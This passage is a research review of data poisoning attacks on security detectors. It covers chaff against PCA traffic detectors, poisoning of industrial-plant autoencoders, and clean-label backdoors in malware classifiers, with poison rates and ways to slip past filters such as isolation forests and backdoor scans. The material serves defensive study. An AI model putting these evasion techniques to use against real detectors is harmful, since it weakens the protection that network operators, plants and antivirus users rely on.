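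The choice of α is also a compromise. If it is too low, ordinary variation will keep triggering the rule and the detector will almost never update. If it is too high, the attack can finish before the rule takes effect. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5% for their web traffic after simulating attacks with different shares of poison. Their analysis doesn't cover the possibility that an attacker triggers the rule on purpose to keep the detector out of date.

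### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on ten days of web traffic recorded at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. Their clean data was a random sample of 2,950 from 145,069 requests. They used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing a network's defences, to produce 69 attack instances from 20 exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, scaled so that long requests did not count for more than short ones.

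In one experiment the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector had a window of 250 requests, and each new request replaced the most similar old one. For one instance of each exploit, the researchers added poison until the detector accepted that instance. This took between 2% and 35% of the window size, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved at only about half the speed that i/n predicts, mainly because a real request can only approximate the ideal poisoned point. This slowdown gives a defender little protection, since 88 requests were still enough for the hardest exploit.

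The researchers then asked what share of the traffic an attacker would need if clean requests kept arriving. They took 1,000 clean requests and set the radius so that about 0.1% of clean traffic fell outside it. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the boundary. Turning the limit round gives the critical share for each one:

ν = D/(1 + D)

The 20 exploits needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Fifteen needed at least 13%, and the other five needed less than 10%.

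Kloft and Laskov tested these predicted shares by simulating attacks with the two exploits at the ends of the range. The most distant, an exploit against Microsoft's IIS web server, had a predicted critical share of 15.2%. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. The closest, an exploit against a web administration tool, had a predicted critical share of 5.5%, and the attack succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%. The predictions were very close for a formula with a single variable, but the simulations covered only two exploits and one institute's traffic.

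The amount of traffic an attacker needs to reach 5.5% depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov argue that an attack on a highly visible website could require an exorbitant amount. But their own institute received only about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have to add about 840 a day, or one every 100 seconds, to make up 5.5% of the total. Even the most distant exploit would need only about 2,600 a day, which a single computer could easily send.

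An attacker may not need to keep this up all day either. At 14,500 requests a day, a window of 1,000 requests is fully replaced in less than two hours. The attack depends on the attacker's share of the current window, which could be far above the daily average on a quiet night.

### Where the assumptions break down

Some of the simplifications make the attacker stronger than a real one, which is acceptable when calculating an upper limit. Real attackers rarely know the exact centre and cannot always build a working request that matches the ideal poisoned point. Other assumptions favour the defender, so a guarantee that relies on them may fail.

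The model is a sphere with one centre and a fixed radius. Ordinary web traffic includes short page requests, long forms and automated queries, and a sphere large enough to hold them all also contains a lot of space where no legitimate request falls. A larger radius reduces false positives, but it also brings the boundary closer to intrusions and lets an attacker place each poisoned point further from the centre, which moves the centre more. Barreno and colleagues observed that a tightly fitted sphere is therefore harder to attack.

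Kloft and Laskov extend their theorems to kernels, mathematical similarity measures that allow the accepted region to have a much more complicated shape. Clean data may then no longer be symmetrical around the centre along the direction of the attack, which is one condition for the version with a false positive cap. They report that their bounds were accurate in practice anyway, but they ran the poisoning experiments with a linear kernel, so those results give little evidence about the more complicated shapes.

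They also have the operator set the radius by hand, partly because a detector that adjusted its own radius would give the attacker another target. Many detectors do recalculate their thresholds, including the one that Dolejš and colleagues poisoned.

The formulas can be badly wrong for a malware classifier trained on labelled files, which may have no centre at all. The attacks on single programs in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* needed a poison rate of only about 0.06%, which would move the centre in the sphere model by 0.0006 radii. A mean has to move as a whole, but a more flexible model can learn an exception for one small group of files and leave its other decisions almost unchanged. A small value of ν/(1 − ν) therefore does not mean that a malware classifier is safe.

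The limit also assumes that clean data doesn't drift. Clean points hold the attacker back because they keep pulling the detector's centre towards its original position. If normal traffic changes, they pull it towards the new normal instead, which may be closer to the intrusion. Genuine drift also causes false positives, because the detector rejects new but legitimate traffic. The safe-state rule would then restore an old centre that fits the current traffic even worse. The web experiments drew clean requests at random from a fixed pool, so they could not reveal this problem.

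Training only on accepted data has a similar weakness, because it discards the points that show something has changed. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the defender instead uses a second model to pick out the samples that differ most from the training data. A person examines these samples, and they go into the next training set. This lets the detector follow real change, but its safety depends on that person's judgement, and the sphere calculations no longer apply.

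The last assumption, that the attacker's share ν has a known cap, may be the hardest to satisfy. The defender cannot measure ν directly in an unlabelled stream of traffic, because well-made poison looks like normal data. The cap has to come from outside the detector, for instance from an estimate of how many requests one group could send.

Newer theoretical results also depend on assumptions of this kind. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies models that learn from a long series of datasets, and describes the attacker by how many datasets they poison and how much they can change each one. With a defence that checks successive datasets against each other, the model still converges if the number of poisoned datasets grows more slowly than the total. That result doesn't cover a spammer who poisons every dataset.

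A defender can try to enforce a cap on the attacker's total share of the training window, instead of guessing one, by limiting how many requests from each source enter it. For the closest exploit in the web experiment, with α at 0.5%, the formula requires that share to stay below about 5%. If each address could supply at most 0.1% of the window, an attacker could reach 5% by buying around 50 addresses.

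## Poisoning tests on network and industrial anomaly detectors

A sphere detector learns only the centre of normal activity. Other anomaly detectors learn how measurements vary together, such as which network links become busy at the same time or how the level in a tank follows the flow into it. The limits calculated for the sphere detector don't apply to these detectors, so most of the evidence about poisoning them comes from experiments.

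### A detector that learns directions

The classic case is the backbone detector that Huang and colleagues studied, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004 to spot sudden surges in traffic, including denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with more traffic than it can handle. The poisoning tests used data from Abilene, a research network with 12 access points. Each five-minute interval has 54 traffic volumes, covering both directions of the 15 internal connections and the traffic entering and leaving at each access point.

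These volumes tend to rise and fall together, because one stream of traffic crosses several links and most links follow the same daily cycle. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes advantage of this. It finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation. The detector treats movement along these four as normal and calculates what is left over:

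r = (I − VVᵀ)(y − μ)

Here y is the list of 54 current volumes, μ is their average in the training data, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of V are the four directions. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold.

A flood adds traffic to every link on its route, so it shifts y in a direction that depends only on the route. The detector flags the flood if enough of that shift lies outside the four directions it has learned. To hide a later flood, an attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is collecting training data, so that the detector learns that direction too. The amount of chaff has to vary because the detector subtracts the average, which would remove a constant addition.

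For example, suppose a network has two links whose normal traffic varies independently, with a variance of 9 on the first and 1 on the second. If the detector keeps one direction, it will be that of the first link. A flood that crosses both links equally lies at 45 degrees to this direction, so 71% of its length remains in r. If the attacker adds identical chaff with a variance of 4 to both links, the learned direction turns 22.5 degrees towards the flood, and only 38% of the flood's length remains in r.

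The chaff also raises the leftover variance in the training data from 1 to about 3.3. The detector calculates its threshold from that variance, so the threshold rises too. Together, the two effects would make the largest flood that escapes detection about 3.4 times as large as before.

### What chaff achieved on real traffic

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested variance injection against a PCA-based detector on Abilene data, with an attacker who controls a single access point. The detector trained on one week of traffic and looked for floods in the next. Without poison, it missed 4% of them. Chaff that increased average traffic on the poisoned links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%.

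The attacker in these tests could add traffic but not delay or remove it, and could not falsify the network's measurements, since a mismatch with reports from neighbouring access points might expose the attacker. The most successful attack in the 2008 paper used only the current traffic level at the attacker's own access point. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) compared this attack with one by an attacker who sees every link and knows future traffic. The better-informed attacker hid 38% of floods with 10% extra traffic, and about 90% with 30%. Nobody is likely to have such knowledge, and the researchers thought that adding 30% would probably reveal the poisoning.

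The 10% measures how much traffic the attacker added to certain links, not the share of training data that was poisoned, which is the usual meaning of poison rate. Chaff sent throughout the week could affect a large share of the training measurements. Comparing the 10% with the 0.06% of files in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* therefore doesn't show that the backbone detector is far harder to poison.

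With a false negative rate of 24%, the detector still caught about three floods in four. The rate is an average over simulated floods on all 144 routes through the network, at each of the 2,016 five-minute intervals in a week, and floods may have been much easier to hide on some routes than on others. All the simulated floods had the same volume, which may be unusual on a quiet route but normal on a busy one.

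### Raising the chaff week by week

The detector retrains every week and leaves out any measurements it has flagged. An attacker can therefore move it in small steps, as with the sphere, by adding a little more chaff each week. Rubinstein and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice slowly heating water. Their 2008 paper reports a 50% chance of evasion when the traffic volume rose by 5% a week over three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that the slow attack needs much less chaff and only moderately more time.

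The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than the evidence for the one-week attack. For their 2009 tests, Rubinstein and colleagues had to generate artificial weeks of traffic modelled on one real week, because the real data changed too much from week to week for the PCA detector to work consistently. They argue that steady traffic is an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is a strong result. This is a reasonable criticism of PCA, but it does not show how well a slow attack would work on real traffic, where weekly changes might undo some of the attacker's progress or hide it.

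The detector was also fragile without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues studied a week of traffic from Abilene and the European network Geant and found the detector difficult to tune. Its results depended on how many directions it kept, and a routing outage during training could distort what it learned. Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more directions did not protect it from poisoning.

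### ANTIDOTE and its limits

A few extreme measurements can easily distort PCA because variance squares each deviation. The readings −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the last one becomes 30, the standard deviation rises to 11.7, but the median distance from the median stays at 2.

ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed in 2009, uses the existing PCA-GRID algorithm to find the directions in which this median distance is largest. It also measures distances from a form of median instead of the mean. In one illustration with heavy poisoning, ordinary PCA's main direction swung strongly towards the attacker's route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less.

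ANTIDOTE also replaces the formula for the alarm threshold. The original formula assumes that the leftover traffic follows a normal distribution, but extreme values were more common than a normal distribution predicts. With PCA-GRID, the original formula set the threshold far too low, which would have caused many false alarms. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and again uses medians so that a few poisoned measurements cannot raise the threshold much.

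ANTIDOTE and ordinary PCA had almost the same false positive and false negative rates on clean data. Under moderate poisoning, ordinary PCA performed close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE let far fewer floods through, protected nearly all routes, and rejected more of the contaminated training data. Rejecting that data is especially useful against a slow attack, which relies on each week's chaff entering the next training set. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues also report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* (2019) that a robust replacement for PCA has a significantly lower false positive rate under poisoning.

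On clean data, ANTIDOTE's main disadvantage compared with PCA was the extra computation. PCA has an efficient exact solution, whereas ANTIDOTE searches for its directions step by step and finds only an approximate solution.

A bigger concern is that all the attacks in these tests, even the all-knowing attacker's, were designed to fool ordinary PCA, which measures variance. A median resists extreme values only while most measurements are clean, and an attacker who sends traffic all week can alter most of them. Spreading moderate changes over the whole week might work better against ANTIDOTE than a few large bursts, although it would probably take more chaff. The Abilene recordings also date from 2004, so the exact percentages may not hold for a modern network.

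### A water plant that seemed to resist

Industrial plants use anomaly detectors to check whether their sensor readings make physical sense. An attacker might make a sensor report that a full tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows. A detector that has learned how levels, flows and pumps normally relate can flag the contradiction. These detectors often retrain on new data as the plant changes.

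In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings and then reconstructs it. A network trained on normal readings reconstructs them well, so a large error suggests an attack. The data came from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore, and included seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings.

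The attacker knew everything about the detector and controlled one or more sensors. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm. To succeed, the poison had to hide the planned attack without causing false alarms on normal data. None of the ten attacks could get past the detector this way when kept at the size at which it was recorded.

Kravchik and Shabtai then made the attacks smaller, and four of them succeeded. One of the four needed no poisoning, because the reduced attack was already below the alarm threshold of 0.2 (a fifth of the sensor's normal range), and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two more related signals to the model prevented the poisoning in the other three. They concluded that detectors of this kind were more robust than malware or image classifiers, perhaps because physical measurements depend closely on one another.

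### The result reversed

Two years later, they and two colleagues retested seven of the ten attacks and got a different result, hiding all seven in at least some settings (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*). The table shows how much poison their simpler method needed when the autoencoder processed 2 or 30 readings at a time. Each poison sample is a long series of false readings, and the attacker in these tests controlled one sensor.

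| SWaT attack | False water level | Samples needed, 2 readings | Samples needed, 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rises slowly | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | Jumps to a dangerously high value | 1 | 15 |
| 16 | Falls slowly | 3 | Failed |
| 31 | Drops to a low value | 11 | 39 |
| 32 | Jumps to a dangerously high value | 1 | 5 |
| 33 | Jumps to a high value | 2 | 19 |
| 36 | Drops to a dangerously low value | 1 | 32 |

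The figures for attacks 3, 16 and 31 come from a detector with the stricter threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, one or two samples were enough to hide attacks 3 and 16 at every sequence length.

How the researchers recreated the attacks may explain part of the difference. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings but not the true values, so in 2020 Kravchik and Shabtai had to build their poisoned samples from the attack data. In 2022 they applied similar changes to normal recordings, which gave the attacker the true readings as a starting point. A real attacker who controls a sensor would have those readings, so the later test is more realistic in this respect.

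However, the simulated attacks may also have been easier to hide. None of them changed a reading by more than the width of its normal range, whereas some recorded attacks were more extreme. One recorded attack set a water level to 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.

The later result also weakens the advice to include more sensors. In the 2020 study, the detector resisted even reduced versions of attacks 33 and 36 when it modelled four signals from the first tank, but in the 2022 study both attacks succeeded with the same four signals. Neither study tested whether a detector that used all 51 of the plant's signals would resist the attacks.

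The 2020 finding no longer holds for the seven retested attacks. The second study left out the other three. It also poisoned detectors using data from two water distribution systems, one real and one simulated.

### Settings that make the attack harder

Kravchik and colleagues found that three changes made the detector harder to poison. The first was a lower alarm threshold. For attack 7, the attacker needed more poison as the threshold fell, and below a certain point the attack failed. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. But those data cover only one plant over a few days, and a threshold this low might cause false alarms when the season changes or a pump wears.

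Longer sequences also helped in most tests, because the false readings then have to be consistent with one another over a longer period. They lowered the detector's average F1 score across all the SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40.

The last change was to run two detectors, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and raise an alarm if either found a problem. This made the attack much slower but did not stop it. On artificial signals, an attack half the size of the normal range needed 8 poison samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against both together.

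Poisoning is harder when the attacker doesn't know the type of detector. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network. But it reduced the convolutional network's error on the planned attack by about as much as it had reduced the autoencoder's, so a longer campaign might have succeeded.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

The SWaT tests used recordings, in which a false reading changes nothing else. In a working plant, the controller acts on the false reading. If a sensor reports too much flow, the controller closes a valve, which changes the levels in nearby tanks and the readings from other sensors. The detector receives all of these readings, so the attacker has to predict how the plant will respond before sending each poisoned one. The Abilene tests add chaff to recorded backbone traffic, where it causes no such chain of adjustments.

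Kravchik and colleagues studied poisoning with the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 automatic controllers. The attacker wanted to force the plant to shut down by falsifying one sensor for two or three hours. Small changes had no lasting effect because the controllers corrected them, while large ones set off the safety system at once. The same false reading could also shut the plant down at one moment and do nothing at another. Poisoning made the plant less stable and so could cause a shutdown before the attacker was ready.

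The researchers overcame this by training one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. With these models, all four planned attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poison samples. Three caused no alarms, compared with 73 to 276 without poison. The fourth still caused 71 alarms, but they came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The physical process therefore made poisoning harder but not impossible. The attacker's models relied on hundreds of simulated runs for one attack and more than 19,000 for another. A criminal would struggle to run that many trials on a real chemical plant unnoticed, and would need an accurate simulation of it, which a well-funded state might be able to build. The more sophisticated of the two poisoning methods was too unpredictable to use on the simulator, so success on recorded data does not reliably predict success in a running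 plant.

### Detectors trained by many participants

Some security systems use federated learning to train on data from many customers' computers without collecting all the raw data. Each computer trains a local model and sends it to a server, which combines the local models into one. The server may never receive the events used to train a local model, so it can't trace a suspicious pattern back to individual records.

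F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes several attacks on a detector that learns which programs normally start which others. In one, a participating computer reports many rare program launches unrelated to the planned intrusion. The detector bases its alarm thresholds on how rare launches usually are, so these reports lower the thresholds and make the intruder's own launch stand out less. A search for reports about that launch would find nothing, because the attacker never sent any.

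Another attack needs local models with negative values, which the server can discard. The false launches of rare programs are harder to filter, since genuine computers also run unusual programs. A cap on each participant's contribution would have the same weakness as a cap on each email account or internet address.

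## Poisoning spam filters and malware classifiers without lowering their accuracy

Unlike most anomaly detectors, spam filters and malware classifiers learn from labelled examples, so an attacker who wants malicious inputs to pass as harmless might seem to need some examples to be mislabelled. Huang and colleagues thought such attacks unrealistic for personal spam filters, because people have no reason to mislabel their own mail and are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. It is easier to get them to mark a strange but harmless message as spam, so the researchers built an availability attack instead. They made an exception for webmail services such as Gmail, where some users are spammers.

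But several attacks produce false negatives from correctly labelled examples.

### Early attacks on spam filters and worm detectors

In a pseudospam attack, the attacker sends harmless messages containing words from a planned spam campaign. The recipient correctly keeps them as legitimate mail, so the filter learns to treat those words as harmless.

How well this works depends on the words. In simplified form, a filter like SpamBayes gives each word the score

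s = p / (p + q)

where p is the share of spam that contains the word and q is the share of legitimate mail that does. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind. A rare word that appears in 20 spam messages and no legitimate ones has a score of 1. Twenty planted messages lower it to 0.5, at which point the word tells the filter nothing. But if the word appears in 1,000 spam messages, the same twenty lower its score only to 0.98. Pseudospam therefore suits a campaign built around an unusual product name better than one full of common spam vocabulary.

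Two attacks from 2006 exploited systems that automatically generate signatures for computer worms. In the red herring attack on Polygraph, by Newsome and colleagues, later worms dropped the useless features that Polygraph had learned to require. Perdisci and colleagues instead mixed noise into the network traffic from which the signatures were generated. If a generator keeps only features that all its samples share, a few decoys without the worm's real features can leave it with nothing useful.

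*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) credits the red herring attack as the first suggestion that an attacker need not control the labels. In the paper's own backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern that the detector has learned to classify as benign, whereas in the red herring attack the attacker leaves out a pattern that the detector has learned to classify as malicious.

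### How harmless files teach a shortcut

Targeted poisoning trains the detector to miss one particular file, as in the attacks on single programs in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. The poisoned samples have to resemble that file, so they are of little use for other files. A backdoor takes similar effort to prepare, but the attacker can reuse the same trigger in many malicious files.

The trigger is a combination of feature values, and it works because the combination is rare even if each value is common. Suppose a training set has 300,000 malicious and 300,000 harmless files, and one value occurs in 30,000 of each. If the attacker adds 6,000 harmless files with that value, the harmless share of the files that have it rises from 50% to only 54.5%. But if a combination of eight values occurs in just 15 malicious and 15 harmless files, adding 6,000 harmless files with that combination raises the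 harmless share to 99.75%, so the detector learns to treat the combination as a strong sign that a file is harmless.

The example also shows why accuracy barely changes. If the combination is equally rare in a clean test set of 200,000 files, about ten files have it, and five of those are malicious. Missing all five would lower accuracy by 0.0025 percentage points. The rule causes errors only on files that carry the trigger, and the operator has almost none to test.

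Correct labels make the attacker's job harder. An ordinary harmless program already has many features that mark it as harmless, so the detector can classify it correctly without relying on the trigger. The detector learns to rely more on the trigger if the rest of the file looks suspicious, because the trigger is then the best explanation for the harmless label.

### Backdoors in three kinds of file

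Severi and colleagues tested their attack on Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. They assumed an attacker who can upload files to a shared repository but cannot set their labels.

The Windows data came from the first edition of EMBER, with 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, half of them malicious. The researchers trained two detectors on it, an ensemble of decision trees (LightGBM) and a neural network. The PDF collection, Contagio, had 10,000 files, also half malicious. The Android collection, Drebin, had 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. All four detectors were good before the attack, with F1 scores between 0.986 and 0.998.

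The researchers chose a trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a detector's decisions. They compared three ways of setting the trigger's feature values. Two chose each value separately, favouring values that were rare or had little influence on the decision. The third used a combination of values that already occurred together in real harmless files, which should make the poison harder to find.

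The table gives some of the results, counting only malware that the unpoisoned detector caught. The decision tree results come from separately chosen values, and the others come from natural combinations.

| Files | Detector | Features in the trigger | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Decision trees | 8 of 2,351 | 0.25% | 69.1% |
| Windows | Decision trees | 8 of 2,351 | 1% | 97.2% |
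| Windows | Neural network | 32 of 2,351 | 1% | 94.9% |
| PDF | Random forest | 30 of 135 | 1.5% | 78.9% |
| Android | Linear classifier | 30 of over 545,000 | 2% | 57.1% |

An operator would have seen almost no change in performance. The decision trees' accuracy on clean files stayed near 98.6%, changing by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and their false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 points. The neural network's false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. On Android, accuracy fell by no more than 0.03 points.

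More poison did not always help the attacker. With a 16-feature trigger and one of the strategies that chose values separately, the attack on the neural network succeeded 79% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5% but only 46% at 2%. Trigger size mattered more for this detector than the number of poisoned files, so a defender can't judge the danger from the poison rate alone.

Severi and colleagues say that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so poisoning 1% of them would take at least 100,000 files, compared with 6,000 in the EMBER tests.

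Not knowing the detector hindered the attacker only slightly. When the attacker designed the trigger using the neural network and then used it against the decision trees, the trees' accuracy on malware with the trigger still fell by about 82 percentage points at a 1% poison rate. An attacker with access to only 20% of the training data did nearly as well as one with access to all of it.

Restricting the attacker to features they could change in practice made more difference. Only 35 of the 2,351 EMBER features can be edited directly, because the rest come from a hashing step that is hard to control, and only 17 of those 35 can be changed independently. When the attacker was limited to these 17 and had to design the trigger on a stand-in model, the attack succeeded about 45% of the time against the trees and 43% against the neural network. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the data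 and used a natural combination of values, success against the trees fell to about 11% at a 1% poison rate and reached 40% only at a 4% rate.

### What the filters caught

Severi and colleagues then poisoned 1% of the training set using the 17 editable features and tested three filters that a defender could run before training. HDBSCAN groups similar files, the spectral signatures method searches for a direction in which poisoned files stand out together, and isolation forest removes files that are easy to isolate from the rest. The table gives the attack success rate before filtering and after each filter.

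| Detector and trigger values | No filter | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, rare values | 40.7% | 25.8% | 28.8% | 0.8% |
| Decision trees, natural combination | 16.8% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 16.3% |
| Neural network, rare values | 59.0% | 64.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Neural network, natural combination | 15.4% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 19.7% |

The isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files with rare values, along with 11,184 harmless files in the test on decision trees. It did equally well against the strategy that favoured values with little influence. But when the poisoned files used natural combinations of values, it found only 204 of the 6,000 in one test and 175 in the other.

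HDBSCAN consistently discarded too many harmless files for the number of poisoned ones it found. It found at most 3,825 poisoned files and discarded between 93,000 and 138,000 harmless ones, roughly a third to nearly half of the harmless files in the training set. The spectral filter discarded about 45,000 harmless files each time and found fewer than 1,000 poisoned ones. In one case that was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 15.4% to 3.1%, but in another the attack succeeded slightly more often after filtering.

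The isolation forest's good results depended on the generous assumption that the defender knows the attacker will target the 32 most important features. The filters therefore examined only those features. When the isolation forest examined all the features, it found only about 1% of the poison.

Severi and colleagues correctly conclude that no filter could isolate the poison that used natural combinations. However, that attack got only about one malicious file in six past the detector in these tests. That rate might be enough for an attacker with many variants to spare, but the attack that the filters failed to stop was fairly weak.

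In the tests without the 17-feature limit, the unpoisoned neural network often failed to recognise the poisoned files as harmless when the trigger's values were chosen separately. This suggests another check, which is to run newly collected "harmless" files through last month's detector and see whether it classifies many of them as malicious. Triggers built from natural combinations of values would have passed this check too, as the difference in accuracy was only about 0.3 points.

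### A backdoor for one malware family

The Windows backdoor would work for any malware that carried the trigger, but attackers have little reason to protect one another's malware. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware family. Malware from one author tends to share certain traits, so the detector should pass a malicious file only if it has both those traits and the trigger.

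The attacker uses a stand-in detector to search for such a trigger. The search rewards triggers that make the attacker's own malware pass and penalises those that change the verdict on other malware or harmless apps. The attacker then adds the chosen trigger to randomly selected harmless apps, which keep their correct labels.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 134,759 harmless Android apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. The detector was a neural network with 10,000 features, and the poison rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. They attacked on behalf of ten families, five of which appear below.

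| Protected family | Its own malware missed | Other malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Both columns refer to malware with the trigger added. Files without it were unaffected, and the F1 score stayed between 0.923 and 0.928 for all ten families, compared with 0.926 before the attack. Other criminals don't know the trigger, so the effect shown in the last column makes little difference to what gets past the detector in practice. It matters to a defender searching for a backdoor, because a trigger that works on more kinds of malware is easier to find by chance.

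The attack was hardest to limit to one malware family when that family resembled the others. Cussul and Tencentprotect share many features with other families, so the detector has fewer features to distinguish them by. Airpush samples contain many malicious features, which a small trigger could not always outweigh. Tuning the attack for Airpush raised the success rate to 90.8%, but the trigger then also worked on 42.3% of other malware.

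The attack can succeed even when a company already has older samples of the family. For three of the families, Yang and colleagues put about two thirds of the samples into the training set, correctly labelled as malware, and the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time. When the attacker had only 10% of the training set, the success rate for Tencentprotect fell to 49%, but it recovered to 91% with 20%.

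### Why scans for backdoors missed it

Many backdoor scans assume that a trigger works on any file. Neural Cleanse searches for one small change that would make every malicious file pass. STRIP mixes a suspect file with many clean ones and checks whether the verdict stays the same, which would suggest that a trigger is overriding the other content. MNTD trains thousands of small practice models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains another model to tell the two halves apart. A trigger that fails on most malware may not produce the response that these methods look for.

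Yang and colleagues measured STRIP and MNTD by AUC, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing. STRIP scored 0.80 against a conventional backdoor and between 0.40 and 0.49 against the selective one. For MNTD, the scores were 0.96 and between 0.52 and 0.55. MNTD also scored 0.92 against the Windows backdoor of Severi and colleagues, though at a poison rate of 4%.

Narrowness probably explains only part of this. For the conventional backdoor, the researchers trained MNTD on triggers made from the most strongly harmless features, the same kind that the attack used. For the selective backdoor, they trained it on triggers drawn from all 10,000 features, which made the search much harder. The backdoor for Cussul also got past MNTD, even though its trigger worked on two thirds of all other malware and so was hardly narrow.

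The failures of the other two methods are even weaker evidence about narrowness. Neural Cleanse was built for detectors with many classes, not two. Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned samples in the neural network's activations, wrongly reported poison in the malware class and gave similar warnings for models nobody had attacked.

A defender could scan for a backdoor one malware family at a time. Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could respond by splitting the family into smaller groups with a separate trigger for each. The attacker could also protect only new variants, which the defender has never seen.

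### What the attacker pays to stay hidden

The filter tests suggested that poison cannot be both strong and well hidden. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) examined this trade-off directly in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They kept the same features in the trigger, varied only how they chose the values, and recorded the attack's success and the share of the poison that an isolation forest caught.

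They used decision trees throughout, with 120,000 training files from the 2018 edition of EMBER and 208,000 from *EMBER2024*, at a poison rate of 1%. They compared picking the harmless files to poison at random with picking them by their resemblance to malware. The table shows results for files that resembled malware.

| Trigger values | 2018: attack success | 2018: poison caught | 2024: attack success | 2024: poison caught |
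|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| High but not rare | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Low influence, often found together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Natural combination | 86.9% | 0.0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Copied from a typical harmless pattern | 42.7% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The success rates are for detectors trained on unfiltered data. A defender using the filter would have removed all the poison in the top row, so that attack would have failed despite its reported 99.1% success rate. A paper that gives only success rates can therefore make the wrong attack look most dangerous.

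The strategies in the lower rows are harder to defend against. On the 2018 data, an attacker who switched from rare values to a natural combination lost 11 points of success, but the filter caught almost none of the poison. On the 2024 data, one strategy lost almost no success, and about 90% of its poison got past the filter. HDBSCAN and spectral signatures showed broadly the same pattern. Spectral signatures caught between 59% and 98% of the poison for the two most conspicuous strategies from the earlier study, but at most 10% for the "high but not rare" and "low influence" strategies in the table.

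The choice of files mattered at least as much as the choice of values. With randomly chosen files, none of the eight strategies exceeded 17.4% on the 2024 data, and the natural combination reached only 7.2%. Choosing files that resembled malware raised the natural combination to 72.3%, as one would expect if a classifier learns more from a trigger when the rest of the file looks suspicious. The weakness of the stealthy attack in the earlier filter tests is therefore little reassurance, because those tests did not select files this way.

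Accuracy on clean files again did not reveal the poisoning, staying between 97.6% and 98.0% on the 2018 data and between 98.5% and 98.9% on the 2024 data. Each success rate is the average of three runs, and for some strategies the standard deviation was nearly 20 points, so small differences between the middle rows of the table mean little.

### From feature vectors to working files

Utomo and colleagues edited the numerical features of programs and did not build any poisoned files, though they restricted the trigger to features that an attacker could plausibly edit. Severi and colleagues also edited feature lists to get their Windows and Android results, although their Android trigger used only entries that an attacker could add to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and hardware needs. For PDFs, they modified the documents themselves and extracted the features again.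 Their editing tool had faults, so they used only the documents that it had altered correctly.

A feature list can contain a combination that no working program could have, so an attack's success on feature lists is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of its success on real programs. To gauge the gap for Windows, Severi and colleagues tried to add triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox. They succeeded in adding the trigger for the decision trees to 75 of the harmless programs, and all 75 still appeared harmless. Two antivirus products did not change their verdict on any of the altered harmless files.

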